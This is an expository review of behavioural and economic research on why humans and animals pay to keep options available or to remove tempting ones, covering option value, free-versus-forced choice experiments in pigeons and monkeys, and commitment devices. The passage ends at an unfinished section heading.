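# Behavioral evidence that humans and animals pay to keep choices available

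## What it means to pay for a choice

People often give up something they want in order to keep an alternative available. They buy refundable tickets, put off decisions, and stay in touch with employers they do not expect to work for. Other animals do something similar in experiments. Since about 1970, psychologists have let rats, pigeons and monkeys pick between a free choice, with two or more rewarded options, and a forced choice, with only one option. Later researchers studied versions of the same question in people and, most recently, in AI systems. Some of these sacrifices bring a real advantage, while others seem to bring nothing except the choice itself, and it is often hard to tell them apart.

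*Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) begins with a student who cannot decide whether to become a computer programmer or a poet. To keep both careers possible, he has to take classes in both subjects. This takes time and effort, and leaves him proficient in two fields but expert in neither. The sacrifice may be worthwhile if another year of classes will teach him which career suits him. If he already knows he will be a programmer, and keeps attending poetry seminars only because he dislikes the thought of having given poetry up, the sacrifice spares him that feeling but doesn't help him choose.

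In this research, an option is a course of action still available to the chooser. A menu is the set of options they will later choose from.

### Reasons for wanting a choice

The obvious reason to want a choice is that it can lead to a better result. The value a choice has for this reason is called its instrumental value. In his lectures *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the example of a restaurant, where his dinner is more likely to suit him if he orders it himself after seeing the menu. How much the choice helps depends on the circumstances. It helps less if he is drunk or too eager to show off his French, and in an exotic restaurant he might eat better if his more knowledgeable friends ordered for him.

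Scanlon had other reasons to value having a choice. He wanted to choose his wife's anniversary present, although she would have picked one she liked better, because the gift would express his thoughts about her. He might also order his own dinner, even if he chose badly, to avoid publicly admitting that he knew little about food. The same considerations can count against having a choice. If a friend and a stranger were competing for a job, he might prefer that the result not depend on him.

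Experimenters use one term, the intrinsic value of choice, for whatever a chooser will give up to have a choice beyond its instrumental value. They calculate it by subtracting the choice's practical benefits, so any benefit they overlook is mistaken for a liking for choice itself. Much of the argument over the experiments is about this subtraction.

Choosers pay in four currencies:

- **Forgone reward:** an animal or a person takes the alternative that pays less because it includes a choice.
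- **Money:** a traveller pays a surcharge for a ticket she can cancel.
- **Effort:** the student sits through extra classes.
- **Delay:** someone postpones a decision, and the benefits arrive later or the opportunity passes.

Forgone reward is easier to work with than effort or delay, because what the chooser gives up and what it gets in return are in the same units. To convert effort or delay into those units, an experimenter has to know what else the chooser could have earned with the same hundred lever presses or the same hour.

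### What an open option is worth

Suppose a person can have A, which is worth 60 for certain, or B, which will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0 with equal chance. If she must choose today, she should take A, because B is worth only 50 on average. Now suppose she can wait until tomorrow, when she will learn what B is worth. Half the time B will be worth 100 and she will take it, and the rest of the time it will be worth nothing and she will take A. Keeping B open raises her average from 60 to 80, so it is worth paying up to 20 for.

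That difference is the option value: the expected gain from being able to choose later instead of committing now. In symbols, where E stands for the average over everything that might happen and max for the larger of two amounts,

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

The first term is the average value a person gets by looking and then taking the better item. The second is the average value she gets by taking whichever item is better on average, without looking. The difference can never be negative, since a person who looks can always ignore what she sees. But it can easily be zero, as small changes to the example show, with A worth 60 throughout.

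| What B may turn out to be | News before the later choice | Commit now | Choose later | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 0 | the full truth | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 or 0 | none | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 50 or 0 | the full truth | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 100 or 70 | the full truth | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| 100 or 0 | a forecast that is right 8 times in 10 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 100 or 0 | a forecast that is right 6 times in 10 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

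If no news will come, the person faces the same choice tomorrow as today, and waiting gains her nothing. If B can never be worth more than 50, she will take A whatever the news is, and if B is worth at least 70, she will take B whatever the news is. The weak forecast carries some information about B, but even a favourable forecast raises B's average only to 60, which A already offers. News is worth something only if it could change her choice. The same rule limits what anyone should pay for news. In an example from *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a clairvoyant who charges $100 for a stock market forecast is worth consulting only if acting on the forecast is expected to bring in more than $100.

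These figures are averages calculated before the outcome is known, so a single result can mislead about whether the payment was worthwhile. Half the time, someone who pays 10 to keep B open will finish with 50, less than she would have had by taking A. The payment was still worthwhile because it brought her average to 70.

### Uncertain tastes and irreversible steps

Ordinary choice theory gives people little reason to prefer a larger menu. A person who knows what she likes will pick the best item, so a menu is worth exactly what its best item is worth. Adding fish to the menu doesn't make it more valuable to someone who always orders steak.

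Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who depart from this rule. They rank every menu at least as high as any smaller menu inside it, but they may like two menus combined better than either alone. He proved that such people behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. Suppose a diner values fish at 10 and steak at 4 in one mood, the reverse in another, and thinks each mood equally likely tomorrow. A restaurant that serves only one of the two dishes is worth 7 to her on average. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because she can always order the dish that fits her mood. The arithmetic is the same as for A and B, except that what she learns later is her own mood.

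A theorist can explain any preference for a larger menu by supposing some hidden mood in which the person would want the extra item. An experimenter can therefore learn very little from the preference alone about whether choice has intrinsic value, and more by also observing what people later choose. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (2013), Ahn and Sarver analysed the initial preference for flexibility together with the later choices, and worked out when the two are consistent, meaning that the person has correctly foreseen her own choices. Considering both also lets a theorist separate how likely a mood is from how much the person would care about her dinner in it. A diner who repeatedly pays to keep fish on the menu but never eats it is unlikely to be preparing for a change of taste, unless the mood in which she would want fish is very rare. Many experiments avoid the problem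 by using money or identical food pellets as rewards, because more is better in any mood.

Kreps's diners never want a smaller menu, but people who expect temptation sometimes do. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended his analysis so that diners can prefer commitment in some circumstances.

Five years before Kreps, Arrow and Fisher (1974) had also arrived at the value of flexibility, but by studying irreversible decisions, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997) restated the argument in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. An owner can develop or preserve a tract of land in each of two periods, but development is permanent. The owner does not yet know the future benefits but will know them by the start of the second period.

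Using the earlier numbers, suppose development earns 25 in the first period and preservation earns 10. In the second period, developed land is worth 60, and preserved land is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0. Developing at once yields 25 + 60 = 85. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average will value waiting at 10 + 60 = 70 and recommend development. Fisher remarked that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had worked this way. An analyst who allows for what the owner will learn values waiting at 10 + 80 = 90 and recommends waiting. The option value is the difference between 90 and 70, or 20, and the owner pays 15 in first-period income for it.

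Irreversibility makes waiting more valuable, but waiting is not always the better choice. If development earned 35 in the first period, waiting would cost 25 and the owner should build at once, even though the option value would still be 20. Economists have used similar names for two amounts that are easy to confuse: the value of learning, given that the owner preserves the land, and the net value of preserving it. Traeger (2014) separates them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. In the original example, the value of learning is 20 and the net value is 5. A payment should be compared with the 20, because the net value is what remains after subtracting the payment.

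The argument also depends on how information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information comes with time, whatever the owner decides about development. The student, however, may be able to find out whether he is a poet only by writing poems for a teacher. The classes would then give him that information as well as the option, and an observer who counted only the option would undervalue them.

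### When a payment counts as overpayment

Overpayment is how much a payment for an option exceeds its option value, measured in the task's rewards. In the first example, someone who pays 25 to keep B open overpays by 5. If no news about B is coming, she overpays by the full 25.

People and animals pay for a choice when they give up some reward to keep it. A preference for choosing doesn't show this by itself. In *Choosing to choose or not*, Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022) let people experience both their own choices and a computer's picks, with identical outcomes, and 83% then preferred to choose for themselves. They gave up nothing, so this figure measures how common the preference is but not how strong. To measure its strength, experimenters have to make choosing less rewarding than not choosing. Munuera and colleagues (2023) did this with 36 people in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies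 with individual risk attitudes*. The better of two freely chosen targets always gave a reward with probability 0.75, while the probability on the forced side rose from 0.75 to 0.85 and then to 0.95. Anyone who has learned these odds and still takes the free side in the last stage gives up, on average, at least a fifth of a reward each time.

The condition about learning is needed because players who do not yet know what the options pay have good reason to try them, and exploration costs money. Shin and Ariely therefore declined to treat players' lost earnings in the first version of their "door game", in which neglected options vanish, as evidence of irrationality. Some animals also seek information they cannot use, so if choosing reveals the outcome sooner, they may be giving up rewards for the information rather than for the choice itself.

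Caution about risk can also look like a love of choice. Suppose option A pays 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and option B pays the reverse. Choosing before the toss yields 50 on average and choosing after it yields a certain 100, so the option value is 50. A cautious person might pay 55 to choose after the toss, because she prefers a certain 45 to a gamble that averages 50. She has paid 5 more than the option value to avoid risk, so her payment is not evidence that she enjoys choosing.

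Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, tried to address most of these problems at once. In the gains part of the experiment, 50 participants chose between pairs of unfamiliar shapes, one of which was worth £10. No rule connected the shapes to the money, so a participant's own choice was worth £5 on average. Before each choice, the participant could hand the decision to a computer advisor whose success rate and fee were shown on the screen. An advisor that was right nine times in ten and charged £1 would be worth about £8, so keeping the decision would cost about £3. The researchers hid the outcomes during this stage so that participants couldn't learn anything by choosing. They also asked participants how often they thought they picked correctly, and measured their attitudes to risk and loss with separate gambles.

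Participants delegated half the time only when the advisor was worth £8.15, which suggests that they would forgo £3.15 to decide for themselves. But they believed they were right about 57% of the time, when they were actually right 50% of the time. Once the researchers allowed for this, the figure fell to £2.50, so about a fifth of the apparent preference for control came from participants overestimating their skill. The correction is rough because it uses one estimate from the end of the session to represent participants' beliefs over 120 decisions, but the remaining £2.50 is a quarter of the £10 prize, which is a lot for errors in the correction to explain.

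Even overpayment as well documented as this may not be a mistake, because participants may care about things other than money. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a person could prefer $100 from her own efforts to $110 from someone else's. If so, she has spent $10 on a satisfaction, which is no more irrational than buying a concert ticket. The researchers think that their participants knew what they were doing, since on average they estimated quite accurately how well they delegated. But this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone can guess correctly that he gets about seven in ten of these decisions right without noticing that nearly all his errors come from keeping control.

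An appeal to the pleasure of choosing can excuse any loss, so it needs independent support. Someone who enjoys choosing should buy less of it as the price rises but still buy some after seeing exactly what it costs, whereas someone who has misjudged the odds should stop once she understands them. In *Choosing (not) to Choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) separate the value a person places on outcomes from the value she places on who decides. They first estimate how much she cares about outcomes, using decisions that she always makes herself and at no charge. The value she places on who decides can be negative. Most participants preferred to choose for themselves, but a significant minority were averse to it, and an average over both groups would understate how strongly each one felt.

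Experimenters cannot explain the odds to an animal or ask how confident it is, so they have to rely on long training instead. If a pigeon still gives up grain for a choice after hundreds of trials with the same payoffs, ignorance of the payoffs is a poor explanation for its behavior.

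## From 1970: rats, pigeons and monkeys prefer free to forced choice

In 1970 Voss and Homzie gave rats two paths through a maze to the same food. One path went straight there, and the other offered a choice of routes. The rats preferred the path with the choice, and Voss and Homzie concluded that choice has a value of its own.

Later experimenters kept the two-stage design, in which an animal first decides whether to have a choice and then, if it has one, makes it. Munuera and colleagues, who used the same design with people in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, call the conclusion that rats prefer to have a choice open to debate. A branching path also gives a rat more to explore and lets it vary its route between runs, and a rat might like either of these without caring about choice.

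### How a pigeon shows a preference

Most of the evidence comes from pigeons pecking at small lit disks, or keys, on the wall of a chamber. Psychologists test them with a procedure they call concurrent chains. A typical version runs like this:

1. Two white keys light up. Each has its own timer, which runs for an unpredictable period, 30 seconds on average. Once a key's timer has run out, the next peck on that key takes the bird to the following stage.
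2. The white keys go dark and coloured keys light up. A bird that got here by the left white key might find two coloured keys that can both deliver food. If it came by the right one, it finds only one.
3. After 20 seconds, the first peck on a food key gives the bird a few seconds' access to grain. Then the white keys light up again.

The white keys are the initial link, and the coloured keys are the terminal links. Both terminal links last the same time and end with the same food, so a second food key doesn't help the bird get more food, or get it sooner. The experimenter measures preference as the share of pecks on each white key.

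Counting pecks on the coloured keys would be misleading, because if the bird were rewarded only for fast pecking on one key and only for slow pecking on another, it would peck the first one more, whichever it preferred. In concurrent chains, the bird shows its preference before it has to meet either requirement.

Many pigeons also favour one side of the chamber, so experimenters swap which side leads to free choice. Suppose a bird makes 52.5% of its pecks on the left when the left key leads to free choice, and 47.5% on the left when the right key does. Its preference for free choice is the difference between these shares, 0.05. A bird that always pecked the free-choice side would score 1. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005), in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, put the usual preference at 0.1 or less, which is slight.

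### What else a second key brings

Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, found that pigeons preferred two lit food keys to one, though they might have preferred the bigger display rather than the choice. Adding a useless lit key to the forced side would match the displays, but it would also affect what the bird knows as well as what it can choose. If the two keys have different colours, the bird can see at once which one works. Catania's pigeons preferred such a pair to two keys of the same colour, only one of which worked, where they had to find the food key by pecking.

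Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, dealt with this by lighting four keys in every terminal link. Free choice had three green keys, which gave food, and one red key, which did not. Forced choice had one green key and three red ones. Both displays had four lit keys, one a different colour from the other three, so they were equal in number, variety and information. The pigeons still consistently preferred free choice.

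Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, notes that the preference for free choice grew in two of the four pigeons as the wait for food rose from 10 to 20 and then 30 seconds. If pigeons enjoy having a choice when the keys light up, the choice should matter more to them when the food takes longer to arrive. The increase fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because only two birds showed it.

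Two keys also give a pigeon more surface to peck. Catania and Reich (1982), in *Key area versus number of keys in the pigeon's preference*, made the total area equal and found that pigeons still preferred two keys. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, tried several key sizes. Their birds reliably preferred two medium keys to one large key, but usually chose one medium key over two small ones.

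The birds did not care whether a single key was medium or large, so comparing two medium keys with one large key was a fair test of whether the number of keys mattered, and the birds preferred the two keys. They disliked small keys, usually enough to cancel the attraction of having two. This is one of the few cases in the pigeon work where a bird had to give something up to get a choice, and it usually refused, even though it would have lost only a comfortable target.

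### An option the birds almost never used

Catania, de Souza and Ono tested whether pigeons want a second food key even when it is of no use to them. Their five birds first learned about three keys separately: green gave food after 20 seconds, yellow after 40, and red never. The researchers then paired green with yellow for free choice, and green with red for forced choice. Each terminal link ended with the first delivery of food, so green always gave food before yellow could, and the yellow key had no option value.

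The pigeons seem to have learned this, because they pecked yellow at well under 1% of the rate at which they pecked green, and one bird never touched yellow or red in any of these sessions. Even so, all five shifted toward the side with the yellow key, although the shift was small in two of them and did not last in a third. The researchers then removed the yellow key for four birds and later put it back for three of these. Across all these changes, preferences moved in the expected direction 10 times out of 12, which would happen by chance about once in fifty tries.

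This count excludes two more birds. Equipment faults had spoiled one bird's early sessions, and the other pecked the left key so persistently that it hid any other preference, although this bird did eventually come to prefer free choice. The researchers compared the two to failed laboratory preparations in biology, which scientists discard. Excluding a bird because of faulty equipment is reasonable, but excluding one because of how it pecks is riskier when the preference is this small, because the experimenter decides after seeing the bird's behavior.

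The review *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) describes a similar observation in zoo polar bears, which paced less and played more when they could enter their private dens, though they spent only 2% more of their time there. The bears may have valued having the dens available, but an open door also changes other things in an enclosure, and the bears didn't have to give anything up for access.

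### Novelty and favourite places

Ono (2004), in *Effects of experience on preference between forced and free choice*, tested how much pigeons' preferences depend on their recent experience. He first gave some birds forced choice on both sides, others free choice on both sides, and others a mixture across sessions. When he then tested them, their preferences moved quickly toward whichever condition they had not met recently, so birds that had just had only free choice moved toward forced choice. The same happened when only half of the terminal links ended in food, although the change took longer to appear. Ono's data suggest that recent experience mattered more than the difference between free and forced choice.

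Novelty cannot easily explain all of the earlier results, because in most of Catania's experiments the birds met both conditions every day for weeks, until neither was new. But it could explain part of the results with the yellow key. When the researchers put that key back, the pigeons had not met that condition for some time, so novelty and a preference for choice would both have drawn them to it.

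Goldsmith repeated Catania's 1975 experiment with six hens and again found a preference for two keys over one. The timers ran independently, so a hen that neglected one side reached that side's terminal link less often. Goldsmith then linked the timers to make the hens enter both terminal links about equally often, and the preference weakened. In a last experiment she shortened the average wait in the initial link from 30 seconds to 10, expecting this to strengthen the preference, but it did not return to its earlier level. The hens' original preference may therefore have been partly due to how often they reached each side's terminal link.

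The most recent test gives the least support for a preference for free choice. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026) describes eleven pigeons in a version of the task where every terminal-link peck had a 50% chance of food. Three clearly preferred free choice, seven were roughly indifferent, and one preferred no choice. Two of the three that preferred free choice also strongly favoured one terminal-link key position.

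This suggests that a pigeon might want free choice simply because it lets the bird peck on the side it prefers. A pigeon that likes the left can always peck there when two keys are lit, but often can't when a single key appears sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Experimenters would have missed this reason because they counted only the food.

Some older results count against this explanation. In the experiment with the yellow key, the green key was always in the middle, so the birds could peck in the same place under free or forced choice. Catania and Sagvolden also ran a version in which the odd-coloured key stayed in one position, sometimes where their pigeons had pecked quickly and sometimes where they had pecked slowly. When it was in a quick-pecking position, forced choice offered food there and free choice offered a useless red key. If pecking quickly is a sign of liking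 a position, a bird that cared only about position should have switched to forced choice, but the birds kept preferring free choice. A favourite position therefore explains the behaviour of two of the pigeons in 2026 well, but that of the four in 1980 poorly. Together, these experiments used so few birds that the preference could be real in some pigeons and absent in most.

### Monkeys that set their own schedule

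Suzuki (1999) gave long-tailed macaques a similar concurrent-chains task and varied the chance of a reward. The monkeys preferred free choice, and their preference grew stronger with the number of good alternatives. Adding alternatives does not reliably strengthen the preference in pigeons.

Englund and Cronin rely more on an experiment by Perdue and colleagues (2014) on six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys. The monkeys used a joystick to do four easy computer tasks, such as catching a moving circle with the cursor or matching pictures, and earned food pellets for correct answers. They had to finish all four tasks before starting another block. At the start of each block, a monkey picked one of two icons. One icon opened a menu that let it do the tasks in any order. If it picked the other, the computer set the order, either at random or by copying the order the monkey had chosen most recently.

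Because the tasks were easy, Perdue's monkeys nearly always answered correctly whoever set the order, so choosing it earned them few or no extra pellets. With harder tasks, choosing might have earned them more, since capuchins in an earlier experiment had done better on some tasks when they chose the order themselves.

Each row of the table gives the number of monkeys with a statistically clear preference for choosing. The rows follow the order of the experiment. The researchers introduced new icons from time to time so that the monkeys had to relearn which was which.

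| The computer's order | Experience with the icons | Monkeys that preferred to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the monkey | 50 blocks with each pair | 0 of 11 |
| Copied from the monkey | about 500 blocks | 0 of 5 |
| Random | 50 blocks with each pair | 0 of 11 |
| Random | 500 blocks, first pair | more than half of 11 |
| Random | 500 blocks, third pair | 11 of 11 |
| Copied from the monkey | 500 blocks, first new pair | 1 of 11 |
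| Copied from the monkey | 500 blocks, third new pair | 4 of 10 |

All the monkeys preferred setting their own task order to having a random one, but this is not good evidence that they valued choosing itself. Each monkey had a favourite order, which a random order seldom matches. A monkey that sets its own order can also start with the tasks it finishes fastest and get its first pellets sooner.

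The copied order is the best test of a preference for choosing itself, because the monkey gets an order it likes whichever icon it picks. Englund and Cronin write that monkeys kept their preference for choosing in this condition, but only some of them did. The four in the last row were all rhesus monkeys, out of five tested. Two capuchins had shown a preference with the second pair of icons, but neither did so again with the third. With about 480 test blocks, a monkey needs to pick the choice icon only about 54% of the time to pass the statistical test, so passing it does not imply a strong preference. Still, no monkey clearly preferred the copied order, and a few should have if the results were just noise.

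The rhesus monkeys' preference for choosing may have had two other causes, habit and the display. In hundreds of earlier blocks, choosing had given them a better order than the computer's random one, so they may have kept choosing out of habit. A habit should have faded as they learned that choosing no longer helped, but the number of monkeys that preferred to choose rose with each new pair of icons. The display is harder to rule out. A monkey that chose for itself saw a menu of up to four icons, while the computer's order showed it one icon at a time. Catania and Sagvolden had deliberately removed this difference for their pigeons. In a later experiment, capuchins also selected an icon they liked less to keep it from disappearing, so they at least had to act to keep an option.

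### Why equal rewards seldom reveal a price

When free and forced choice give the same amount of food, extra food can't explain why an animal prefers free choice. But the animal also loses nothing by following a slight preference, which might be for a colour, a position, a change from yesterday, or having a choice.

A pigeon in concurrent chains gives up almost nothing by preferring one key. Both timers keep running, so if it pecks the other key from time to time, it reaches both terminal links about as often as it would without a preference. Its preference for free choice is real, but it would be a stretch to say that the pigeon gives anything up for it.

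Catania, de Souza and Ono gauge the size of the preference by comparing it with a preference for more food. They would expect a difference of roughly 0.05 from a bird that could earn 52.5 rewards an hour on one key and 47.5 on the other. By this estimate, free choice attracts a pigeon about as much as 10% more food would. If so, a pigeon should become indifferent when free choice yields about a tenth less food than forced choice. But this is a calculation, and none of their birds gave up five rewards an hour for free choice.

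Pigeons have soon lost their preference for free choice when experimenters made the free side less attractive. In *Effects of uncertainty in outcomes on choice between compulsory and free choice*, Sakagami and Makise (2000) let seven pigeons choose between two situations. One offered a free choice between a certain reward and a reward that came only half the time, and the other offered the certain reward alone. Six of the birds strongly preferred to have no choice, although under free choice they could have had the certain reward every time by pecking the key for it. They behaved as if a set of options were worth the average of those options, rather than the best of them, as it would be to a rational chooser.

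People were a little more willing to trade points for choice in two computer experiments by Suzuki, which Goldsmith describes. They preferred free choice when it earned them at least as many points as forced choice, and showed no preference when it earned fewer. People who cared only about points would have preferred forced choice when it earned more, so having a choice may have made up for some of the lost points, unless the participants had not noticed the difference in points.

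Researchers can also measure how hard an animal will work for something. Englund and Cronin mention captive mink that spent much more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths when both were open, but worked much harder to reach the baths. Timing alone would have suggested that the mink valued the nest boxes more. Englund and Cronin propose the same kind of test for choice itself, in which an animal has to work for the opportunity to choose.

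### Learned or inherited

Catania and Sagvolden suggested two possible origins for the preference. Animals might learn that whatever they want at the moment is more often available when they have a choice. Or evolution might have favoured animals that prefer free to forced choice.

The evolutionary explanation is easiest to see with food sources that sometimes fail. If each feeding site is empty one day in ten, a bird that knows only one site goes hungry one day in ten. A bird that knows two goes hungry one day in a hundred, provided the sites fail independently. The second bird benefits from staying near both sites, even if it nearly always eats at the same one. In the laboratory the green key never fails, so the yellow key gains the pigeons nothing. But if pigeons inherited a liking for second food sources, they would still want the yellow key there.

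Catania, de Souza and Ono think the pigeons' indifference to the number of keys is a problem for the learned explanation. An animal that has learned to expect more from a choice should want three options more than two. Suzuki's macaques did want more options, and Perdue's monkeys needed hundreds of blocks before they showed any preference, so experience may play a larger part in monkeys. The pigeons' indifference does not clearly favour an evolutionary explanation either. A third feeding site helps a hungry bird, but much less than the second did, because it only reduces the days the bird goes hungry from one in a hundred to one in a thousand.

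Englund and Cronin describe a broader version of the evolutionary argument, in which choosing is an animal's main way of controlling its surroundings, and control helps it survive. Some of their evidence concerns control without a choice between rewards. Monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had stress hormone levels similar to those of monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys with no control over the noise had higher levels. This shows control over something unpleasant is good for monkeys, but unlike the yellow key, the lever had an obvious use, which was to prevent the noise.

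A stronger test would compare species. If the preference evolved because food sources fail, animals with unreliable food should show it more than animals whose food is always there. Englund and Cronin point out that most primates eat varied diets in varied habitats, which might make them especially sensitive to choice. But most research on choice and control has used primates, and too little of it covers reptiles, fish or invertebrates to allow the comparison.

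## From 1972: pigeons and people pay to remove an option

Some smokers flush their cigarettes down the toilet, and some savers put their money into accounts that charge for early withdrawal. They give something up to have fewer options later, whereas Catania's pigeons and Perdue's monkeys tended to prefer more. Economists call these arrangements commitment devices, which people use to remove or penalize some of their own future options. Two years after Voss and Homzie's work with rats, psychologists found that pigeons do something similar.

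### Plans that a later self will break

The economist Robert Strotz gave the usual explanation in 1956. A person who makes the best plan she can today may want to abandon it tomorrow, even if she has learned nothing new. If she foresees this, she can settle for a plan she will actually follow, or she can make the better plan binding. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, trace one example to Strotz: the Christmas clubs of the Great Depression, which made members save through the year for Christmas shopping.

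Whether a plan will last depends on how a reward loses value with delay. Suppose a pigeon can have 2 seconds of grain now, or 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second wait. Under exponential discounting, each second of delay takes away the same percentage of a reward's value. Under hyperbolic discounting, that percentage is largest for the first second and shrinks as the delay grows. A common hyperbolic formula values a reward of size A that is D seconds away at A/(1 + kD), where a larger k means more impatience. In the table, k is 1 for the hyperbolic bird, and the exponential bird's rewards lose 20% of their value per second.

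| Seconds until the small reward | Hyperbolic: small | Hyperbolic: large | Exponential: small | Exponential: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.60 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Both birds take the small reward when they can have it at once. The exponential bird would also have chosen the small reward ten seconds earlier, because an extra wait shrinks both rewards in the same proportion. The hyperbolic bird would have chosen the large reward at that point, but switches when the small one is less than three seconds away. Kurth-Nelson and Redish note that people and animals discount more steeply than an exponential curve at short delays and less steeply at long ones, which makes their preferences reverse.

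Ten seconds before the choice, a bird that discounts hyperbolically should value a menu of both rewards at only 0.18, because it will take the small one. It should value a menu with only the large reward at 0.27. Adding the small reward therefore lowers the menu's value. The first section's definition of option value rules out negative values because it assumes that the chooser's preferences won't change.

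### Pigeons that avoid a temptation

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, offered pigeons these same rewards. When the birds could have either, they always took the small one. The researchers then added an earlier decision, as in concurrent chains. After a wait of T seconds, one alternative led to the choice between the two rewards, and the other led to the large reward alone. When T was short, the pigeons picked the alternative that led to the choice, then took the small reward. When T was long, they picked the alternative that led only to the large reward.

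By doing this, they gave up the option of a quicker reward but got twice as much grain. They valued the quicker reward less when it was still far off.

A hungry bird might also take the small reward to start the next trial sooner. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, ruled out this explanation by making every trial last 60 seconds whatever the bird did. Their six pigeons still shifted their preference toward the larger reward as the delay to both rewards increased.

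A pigeon could do this without foreseeing its own weakness. In Rachlin and Green's experiment, birds that kept the choice always ended up with the small reward, so a bird may have learned only that one key brings a little grain fairly soon and the other brings more a little later. Kurth-Nelson and Redish used computer models to explore how a learner might come to do this. The models estimate the value of each situation from the value of the next. Of four models designed to discount hyperbolically, only one could learn to avoid the temptation. That model averages the values estimated by many exponential learners with different degrees of impatience.

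Suppose the model averages the values of two learners, one for which a reward loses half its value per second of delay and one for which it loses a tenth. When the small reward is available immediately, the average values are 2.00 for the small reward and 1.44 for the large one. Five seconds earlier, the averages are 0.62 and 0.78, so the large reward is worth more. At that distance neither reward is worth much to the impatient learner, so the average mostly reflects the patient learner's values. The model therefore avoids the temptation without predicting that it would otherwise give in.

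In *Impulse Control in Pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) tested whether pigeons would act to block a temptation. A pigeon got a small amount of food at once if it pecked a lit key, and a larger amount later if it refrained. Most birds pecked the key on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour, which lit up earlier and, if pecked, stopped the tempting key from appearing. Three of the ten birds learned to peck it consistently. They did not do so when it had no effect on the later choice, so they were not simply pecking any key that lit up.

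A commitment can also leave the temptation available but punish taking it. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons chose this arrangement more often when the temptation was further off. They occasionally took the small reward anyway and were punished, which left them worse off than if they had not committed.

In all these experiments the birds had a practical reason to avoid the choice, because they chose badly when they had it. Hayes and colleagues removed this reason in *Escape from freedom* (1981) by using Rachlin and Green's arrangement but shortening the immediate reward until it was only a quarter of a second of food. The pigeons began to wait for the larger reward even when they could have had the smaller one at once. They then got the same reward on both sides, so the immediate reward should no longer have mattered, but they still strongly preferred the side with no choice.

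Hayes and colleagues showed that the birds were not responding to a difference in the food they actually got, did not avoid the immediate key when it appeared outside a choice, and did not dislike having several keys in general. Habit is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the same birds had earlier taken the immediate reward when it was bigger, and may have learned from this that the choice side gave poor rewards. The other possibility is that the birds find a temptation unpleasant even when they resist it.

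### The cost of resisting

Economists later built a theory on the same idea for people. In Strotz's account, a person removes a temptation only if she expects to give in to it. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Gul and Pesendorfer added the effort of resisting. They gave each item two values: u, how good the person judges it to be in advance, and v, how tempting it is when she can have it. A menu is then worth

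value of menu = max(u + v) − max(v),

where each maximum is over the items on the menu. The person later picks the item with the highest u + v. The menu is worth that item's u, less a self-control cost equal to the difference in v between the most tempting item and the one she picks.

*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) illustrates the theory with an apple and a brownie. Suppose the apple has a u of 10 and is not tempting at all, and the brownie has a u of 4.

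| How tempting the brownie is (v) | Apple only | Both | Brownie only | What she picks from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | apple |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | apple |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | brownie |

In the middle row, she would pay up to 3 to get rid of a brownie she would not have eaten. Someone who looked only at what she ate would conclude she had wasted the money.

Under the theory, combining two menus can never produce one better than both, so the theory cannot explain why Kreps's diner wants both fish and steak on the menu.

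Toussaert tested the theory by paying people to do a tedious attention task and tempting them to give up some of their earnings to read a sensational personal story written by someone else in the room. Before the task, they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, a choice, or the story for certain. She then used a random procedure to decide which arrangement each person got, so some people who had wanted the story blocked faced the temptation anyway.

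Between 23% and 36% of participants, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, gave the ranking in the middle row of the table, with no access first, the choice second and the story last. Only 2.5% gave the ranking in the bottom row, in which the choice is no better than the temptation. People who think they might give in could also give the middle ranking, so Toussaert asked participants to predict what they would do. Nearly all of those who gave the middle ranking expected to resist. When they had the choice, only one of them read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other participants.

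Since their predictions were so accurate, most of these people probably had not ranked the arrangements carelessly. The evidence that resisting took effort is less direct. Participants as a whole did worse at the task when the story was available, but this could be because they were working to resist it or just because it distracted them.

People in another laboratory task also bound themselves more often than seemed necessary. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could wait a few seconds for a larger reward. They abandoned a wait in only 1.7% of ordinary trials, but when they could make the wait binding, they did so 49% of the time. Binding raised their chance of getting the larger reward only from 0.71 to 0.77.

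### Deadlines, savings, cigarettes and drink

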